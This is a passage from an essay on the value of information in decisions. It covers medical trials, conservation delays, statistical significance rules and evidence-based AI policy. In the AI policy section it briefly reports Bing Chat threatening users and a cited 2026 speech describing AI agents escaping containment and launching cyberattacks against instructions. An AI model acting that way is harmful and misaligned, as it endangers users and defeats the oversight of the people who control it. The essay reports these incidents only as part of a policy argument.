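Even with a sound model, an average can hide risks that matter to the decision-maker. In the frog example from Akinlotan and colleagues, a manager has 100 frogs at a safe site and could test a new site for disease before moving 50 of them there. Moving them would raise the total to 135 frogs if the new site is healthy and lower it to 55 if it is diseased. With even odds of disease, the average after moving them is 95, so the manager plans to leave them where they are. The test has a 40% chance of coming back positive, which would not change that plan. If the test is negative, the average after moving them rises to 117.2.

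The chance that the test changes nothing also depends on the prior. A manager who thought disease only 20% likely would already plan to move the frogs. The test would then be worth 4.9 frogs instead of about 10, and it would have an 81% chance of changing nothing.

Testing can also lead to harm. The test misses disease 27% of the time, so there is a 13.5% chance that the new site is diseased, the test comes back negative, and the manager moves the frogs because of that result. The manager then ends up with 55 frogs instead of 100. The four extra measures that Akinlotan and colleagues propose don't show this risk, because they average over whether the disease is present. A manager who fears a disaster more than a wasted survey should also ask for this probability.

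Summary numbers can also mislead an organisation that compares research projects from different departments. Each department could report either how much the information would raise its expected utility or the buying price, the most it should pay for the information. Abbas and Hazen proved in *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* that these measures are guaranteed to rank projects from different departments the same way only if the organisation is risk-neutral, meaning it values every extra dollar equally.

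In their example, department 1 can do nothing or take an even bet on winning or losing $1,000. Department 2 can take a sure $1,000 or a gamble with a 90% chance of winning $2,000 and a 10% chance of losing $2,000. Each could pay to learn the result of its gamble first. The outcome depends on how cautious the organisation is, which Abbas and Hazen describe with an exponential utility function and a number called risk tolerance. At a risk tolerance of $3,000, the results are:

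| | Gain in expected utility | Buying price |
|---|---|---|
| Department 1 | 0.142 | $459 |
| Department 2 | 0.123 | $623 |

Department 2 expects to earn more, so each extra dollar adds less utility there. If headquarters ranks the projects by utility, it will fund the one that is worth less money.

In *Your Company Could be Buying the Wrong Information* (Gruet, 2026), Abbas says that most people use the utility measure, partly because it is simpler to calculate, and that organisations will lose "significant dollars" as a result. Much applied work assumes risk neutrality, so this problem doesn't affect it. Cautious organisations can avoid the problem by asking every department for a buying price.

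### Looking one step ahead

Myopic analysis values each piece of information as if it were the last available. In the two-option example with a prior of 0.2, one test is worth 0, but two are worth 3.2 if their errors are independent. There is a 16% chance that both results are favourable, in which case B's probability rises to 0.8 and the chooser gains 20 by switching to it.

If each test costs 1, buying both at once has a net value of 1.2. Buying one and then the other only if the first result is favourable, which happens 32% of the time, lowers the expected cost to 1.32 and raises the net value to 1.88. One-step analysis gives the first test a value of 0, which is less than its cost of 1, so an analyst relying on it would buy neither test.

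The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz described a more general form of this problem in 1984. They showed that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information adds almost nothing, so useful information must have increasing returns over some range. According to *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*, this means that people will not buy information in small quantities and will tend to specialise in producing it. The paper also found that Radner and Stiglitz's result needs fairly strong assumptions.

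Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, argues that the result depends on how one measures the amount of information. A small amount can be a small chance of learning something decisive, instead of evidence too weak to change the choice. At a prior of 0.2, a single test that is right less than about 86% of the time is worth nothing, while a 1% chance of learning exactly what B will pay is worth 0.08. Whitmeyer measured the amount of information by how far it is expected to move people's beliefs, and proved that even the first small amount has value if people can choose the most useful information of that amount.

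Increasing returns also affect how to divide a research budget. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* (Frazier and Powell, 2010) studies how to find the best of several alternatives with a limited number of measurements. When there are many identical alternatives, it is often better to ignore some than to measure them all equally.

For example, suppose the chooser has A and ten separate options like B, each with a prior of 0.2. Ten tests spread evenly across the ten options are worth nothing, because one favourable result is not enough for an option to beat A. If the chooser instead tests five options twice each, there is a 58% chance that at least one gets two favourable results, and the ten tests are worth 11.6. Frazier and Powell found that returns diminish once each alternative has been measured enough times.

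Planning the whole sequence of tests, working backwards from the last possible one, fully corrects myopia. At a prior of 0.2 and a cost of 1 per test, the best plan is to keep testing until there is one more unfavourable result than favourable, or four more favourable than unfavourable. Its net value is about 3.6, nearly twice that of the two-test plan.

That calculation is easy because only the difference between the two counts matters. With ten tests that each have two possible results, the analyst faces 20 branches at every step. A five-step plan has 3.2 million paths, and a ten-step plan has about 10 trillion. Some paths lead to the same beliefs and can be merged, but a complex model may need many simulations for each remaining path. Iskandar used 20,000 random draws to estimate a single EVPI.

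Valuing blocks of repeated tests takes less computation. With ten candidate tests, each repeated one to five times, an analyst needs to calculate only 50 values. At a prior of 0.2, this would show that two tests are worth buying together, although it would miss the saving from stopping after an unfavourable first result. One-step analysis can also serve as a quick first check. If a single test is worth more than it costs, a lone decision-maker does better to run it than to decide immediately, because the option to run more tests afterwards cannot reduce its value.

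## When is more research too slow, too costly or an excuse not to decide?

A study can lead to a better choice and still leave people worse off, because it costs money and takes time. In the two-option example with even odds on B, the 80% test raises the expected payoff from 60 to 70. If waiting for the result shrinks every payoff by more than a seventh, it is better to take A at once, even when the test is free. If each month of waiting takes 2% off the original payoffs, it is worth waiting up to seven months for the test, or up to twelve months to learn for certain what B will pay.

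The effect of delay also depends on which option it harms. If only B loses value, the chooser can still take A's 60, so a free test at worst breaks even. The test has no value once B has lost a quarter of its payoff, because B is then no better than A even after a favourable result.

### Patients who cannot wait for the trial

Eckermann and Willan (2008), in *Time and expected value of sample information wait for no patient*, showed that a common way of valuing medical trials overstates their value. Analysts multiplied the value of the result per patient by the number of people who would need treatment while the question remained relevant, leaving out those in the trial. But people treated outside the trial during recruitment, follow-up and analysis can't benefit from the result either, so analysts should leave them out too.

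The correction can change whether a trial appears worth running. In this invented example, 1,000 people a year develop a disease, and the choice of treatment will matter for ten years. Two trials are possible, and each can recruit 250 people a year and then needs three more years for follow-up and analysis.

| | Large trial | Small trial |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 1,000 | 500 |
| Years until the result | 7 | 5 |
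| Value of the result per patient who can benefit | £1,000 | £700 |
| Cost of the trial | £5 million | £3 million |
| Patients counted by the usual method | 9,000 | 9,500 |
| Net value by the usual method | £4 million | £3.65 million |
| Patients who can actually benefit | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Net value after the correction | −£2 million | £0.5 million |

The large trial loses £2 million, even though the usual method ranks it above the small one. The small trial is still worth running because its results arrive two years sooner. Eckermann and Willan concluded more generally that once analysts allow for time, fewer trials are worth running and the best trial size is smaller.

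The table assumes that people outside the trial get whichever treatment currently looks better. Suppose the new drug looks better by £120 per patient, but the health service withholds it until the result arrives. The 4,500 patients who miss out during the small trial then lose a total of £540,000, which is more than the trial's net value.

### Acting while the research runs

A health service can sometimes adopt a treatment while still studying it. In *The option value of delay in health technology assessment* (2008), Eckermann and Willan compare three policies: adopting a treatment without a trial, withholding it during a trial, and adopting it while running a trial. The third avoids the losses from delay, but it makes sense only if the health service can reverse its decision to adopt.

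Research is worth less when reversing a decision has costs, such as retraining staff or taking a treatment away from patients who want it. In the two-option example, suppose the chooser takes A now and can switch to B after a favourable result. If switching costs 5, the gain from a favourable result falls from 20 to 15, and the test is worth 7.5 instead of 10. If switching costs 20 or more, the test is worth nothing.

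*Expected Net Present Value of Sample Information* (Hall, Edlin and colleagues, 2012) applied similar reasoning to a hypothetical trial that would randomly assign 2,000 patients with an early form of breast cancer to standard care with or without the drug bevacizumab. On existing evidence, the drug cost about £90,000 for each extra year of healthy life, more than the British health service would normally pay.

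The researchers compared standard EVSI with a measure that includes the health over time of patients in the trial, patients treated elsewhere before it reports, and patients treated afterwards. They also simulated when the trial would report, which depended on how quickly patients joined and how soon the cancer returned. Standard EVSI never fell below zero, but the new measure did at some of the prices the health service might be willing to pay. A trial that wouldn't change the decision still gives some of its participants the worse treatment. These negative values don't contradict Good's theorem, which covers only free information.

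Standard EVSI was higher than the new measure, even where the new measure was positive. The true gap is larger, because Hall and colleagues did not subtract the cost of running the trial.

They also asked who should get the drug in the meantime. If only trial participants received it, the trial had positive value once the health service would pay more than about £45,000 per healthy year. If everyone received it, the threshold was about £60,000. Above £90,000, restricting the drug caused growing losses, because people outside the trial were missing a treatment that looked worth its price. The estimate of the drug's benefit came from conversations with clinical experts, so these figures illustrate the method but are weak evidence on whether anyone should have run the trial.

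Charities can also act while they learn. GiveWell's *How Do You Value Information?* describes two grants to MiracleFeet, a charity that treats children with clubfoot. One pays for treatment and the other for intensive monitoring to find out how well the programme works, so children can be treated before the results are known.

### The bat and the parrot

Sometimes no such compromise is possible, because the chance to act disappears. The Christmas Island pipistrelle was a bat found only on that Australian island in the Indian Ocean. In *Acting fast helps avoid extinction*, Martin, Nally and colleagues (2012) describe what officials knew about its decline and how they responded. Surveys had shown a marked decline by 1998, and the population fell by more than 80% between 1994 and 2005. In 2006 the government's scientific advisers suggested captive breeding as an option. Researchers who monitored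 the bats urged the minister to capture the remaining ones immediately, but the government did not act.

By January 2009 as few as 20 bats remained. Researchers reported that people already knew enough to breed them in captivity, and predicted extinction by June unless someone caught the survivors. The minister instead recommended a trial with a similar species, and in February set up an expert group. The group advised capture on 28 June, and the government approved a rescue on 1 July. In August the rescuers detected one bat but could not catch it. They recorded the last call on 26 August.

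Practising on another species might have taught keepers something useful, but the trial could help only if it finished while there were still bats to catch. The forecast left about five months for that.

The orange-bellied parrot nearly met the same fate. In March 2010 its recovery team concluded that the bird would disappear from the wild within three to five years. The team decided to strengthen the captive population, began work within a day and had an action plan within three weeks. By 2011 there were more than 170 birds in captivity. Martin and colleagues credit the team's authority and a recovery plan that set out what to do in response to monitoring. The bat's plan called for monitoring and research but did not specify what actions should follow.

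Two cases aren't enough to establish why one species survived. The parrot also had a captive population dating from 1986, and people may have cared more about a colourful bird than a tiny bat. The parrot was still not safe, because releasing 264 captive-bred birds had not established a viable wild population.

Nothing in the account suggests that a VoI analysis caused the delay over the bat. Martin and colleagues accept that extinction may have been unavoidable, and that officials could reasonably have chosen to spend the money on other species. They object that nobody appears to have made that choice, and that the bat was "monitored to extinction".

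### When the analysis favours acting now

A proper VoI analysis can guard against this kind of delay. Conservation workers in southeastern Queensland wanted to protect a koala population that was losing animals to cars, dogs and disease, but thought they might first need to study survival, breeding and the effect of habitat on deaths. Sean Maxwell and colleagues calculated the value of such studies. According to du Toit, in *A dilemma in conservation practice*, they found that the extra information would not make the programme more cost-effective unless its budget rose substantially. This fits the wider pattern in ecology that Holden and colleagues observed.

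But an analysis can also favour research because of how the analyst sets it up. Du Toit, who handled the koala paper as a journal editor, suggests that when nobody knows how cost-effective two options are, an analyst could assume they are equal. One of du Toit's examples is whether to keep the ban on trade in rhino horn or replace it with a legal market. Assuming equality makes information worth the most, even though it sounds neutral. In the two-option example, it means using a prior of 0.6, which raises the value of the test from 10 to 14.4. Someone who prefers to postpone the choice can therefore get a high VoI figure just by claiming not to know how the options compare.

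### Demanding proof

People can also delay a decision by setting a very high standard of evidence. After one favourable result from the 80% test, B has an 80% chance of paying 100 and is clearly the better bet. A chooser who insists on being 95% sure before taking B will still stay with A, so the test, otherwise worth 10, is worth nothing to them. Starting from even odds, that chooser would need three favourable results in a row to take B.

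Abadie, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Value of Evidence-Based Decision Making*, measured how much benefit is lost under a similar rule. They used 4,857 experiments in which the website Upworthy had tested different headlines and images for its stories. An organisation can use such results to adopt a new version whenever its expected effect is positive, given the new evidence and the results of earlier experiments. Many organisations instead adopt a change only if its measured benefit is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a result as large.

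Requiring significance at the usual 5% level lost 22% to 31% of the experiments' value, depending on the statistical model. The rule rejects changes with large but uncertain benefits, and it can also let harmful ones through. If most new ideas are bad and the experiments are very noisy, about 5% of the ideas will pass by luck, and adopting them will make things worse on average.

A website that picks the wrong headline loses a few clicks, but a drug regulator may have good reason to worry more about harmful approvals than missed benefits. The regulator can account for this by giving harm more weight in the calculation, which doesn't require the same 5% significance cutoff for every decision.

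Companies that want to avoid regulation have an interest in a high standard of proof. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies stressed scientific uncertainty for years to delay action against their products. S. J. Green, who had been head of research at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, because asking for more evidence is reasonable when it could change the decision and waiting would do little harm. A company with a selfish motive may still be right that the evidence is weak.

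### Evidence and AI policy

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote Green in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* and worry that calls for "evidence-based AI policy" could have the same effect. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which sets rules for how developers work. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation.

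Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule. But they argue that weak evidence is also a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

They also doubt that better evidence will appear if governments wait. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat sent threatening messages to some users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong. If the people who hold the evidence have reason to hide bad news, a regulator should not be much reassured by hearing none. Past success can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded.

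In VoI terms, a reporting rule can be a cheap test that informs many later decisions. Casper and colleagues call the downside of requiring registration "practically negligible" compared with the risks from AI. They did not measure the cost of complying with all 15 measures, although they note that large developers have already promised some of the most burdensome steps. The benefit also depends on somebody using the reports, which one of their proposals addresses by letting courts compare a developer's documentation with that of its competitors.

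*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues, argued that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence. It is one of the targets of Casper and colleagues, who consider its proposed milestones too vague and report that five of its authors had industry ties not disclosed in the article. Those ties are a reason to examine the argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

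The case for getting evidence before regulating AI is serious, because a government that acts on a guess may regulate the wrong danger, burden developers without making anyone safer, and find the rule hard to repeal. Many supporters of this view want governments to actively seek evidence through testing before release, more public disclosure, monitoring of AI systems in use and legal protection for independent researchers. These measures overlap heavily with the process rules that Casper and colleagues want. The main remaining disagreement is how much evidence a government needs before it restricts what developers can do.

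*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations. In July, a UN scientific panel similarly warned that governments that wait for clear evidence may miss their chance to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

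Other work proposes ways to act before the evidence is complete. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that institutions act on the best available evidence, state what they don't know, monitor the results and revise their controls. Like adopting a drug while its trial continues, this works only if governments can reverse the early measures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks policymakers to set up reporting by leading developers that would generate evidence for researchers.

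*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered in September 2026, describes AI agents that escaped containment and launched cyberattacks against their instructions. Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, called for action now rather than more waiting. Anyone who still wants more evidence after such incidents should say what that evidence would need to show.

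People who want to pause AI development so that researchers can learn more are also making a VoI claim, so they need to say what researchers could find out, how the findings would change what developers do next, and what the world would lose by waiting. The losses might include medical advances, and a pause that binds only some developers could change which ones lead. Some people want a pause mainly because they expect it to reduce danger directly, and that argument doesn't depend on what anyone learns.

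### Learning in effective altruism

People in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others, often try a project "for the info value". They may not expect it to succeed, but they hope to learn whether the idea works. Organisers at Harvard did this in 2022 with a reading group on *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's future. When they had previously assigned people to small groups with a leader, about 60% of those who signed up came to the first meeting and around 15% finished. They then tried holding two large meetings a week, with free pizza, and let people attend either one. Of about 50 people who signed up, 20% came in the first week and 10% finished.

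The organisers concluded that people are less likely to come when nobody will notice their absence. One group of 50 is weak evidence for this, but the drop in first-week attendance was large. They also concluded that people who run a project for its information value often put little effort into it. If it fails, they can't tell whether the idea was bad or they carried it out badly. A pilot run so carelessly that it would fail even if the idea were good has no information value. The results help other groups only if the organisers share them, and people are more inclined to write about their successes.

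People also disagree about how much time to spend on research before trying to help directly. Vinding argues in *Research vs. non-research work to improve the world* that altruists do too little research, because a new consideration can reveal that a promising project is harmful. Vinding suggests that an individual spend a year studying each of three subjects: fundamental values, the most important causes and the best ways to address them.

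In a 40-year career, those three years are worthwhile if they make the other 37 at least 8% more effective. That seems a low threshold for someone choosing between very different causes. The calculation assumes that the person would do no good during the three years and that help is worth the same whenever it comes.

Vinding acknowledges that direct work teaches practical lessons and provides quicker feedback, and that nobody needs more research to know that factory farming is bad. People may use research to avoid acting because research is comfortable, but they may also rush into action because it feels good and looks caring. We can't determine how much research is enough from either bias.

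For the movement as a whole, Vinding recommends focusing mainly on research for at least a few years, since the future might last a million years. The length of the future justifies this delay only if the chance to influence it will still be there afterwards. Vinding raises a similar concern about proposals for a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would think before acting, because civilisation is unlikely to wait and some problems are urgent.

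### Telling learning from stalling

Anyone who proposes more research before a decision should be able to say which result would change the choice, when it will arrive, and what will happen in the meantime, and to whom. The answers are most useful when written down in advance, along with the name of someone who has the authority to act on the result. People who disagree about a danger can often agree on what to do if a particular warning sign appears. Anyone who wants to skip the research should answer the same questions, because if they can name a quick, cheap result that would change the choice, they should usually get it.

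Each short extension of a deadline can look worthwhile even when the whole wait is not. The chooser in the earlier example loses 2% of the original payoffs each month. If the test result is always due in two months, waiting two more months looks better than taking A every time. But if the result comes after ten months, the expected payoff is 56, less than the 60 available at the start.

A missed deadline is therefore evidence about whether the next one will be met. If the result hasn't arrived after two months and the chooser now expects it to take ten more, waiting is worth 53.2 and taking option A immediately is worth 57.6, so the chooser should stop waiting and take A.

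Exploratory research often can't pass these tests, because nobody can say in advance what unexpected things it will find. That is a reason to give it its own budget and let it continue alongside the decision, but it rarely justifies delaying the decision.
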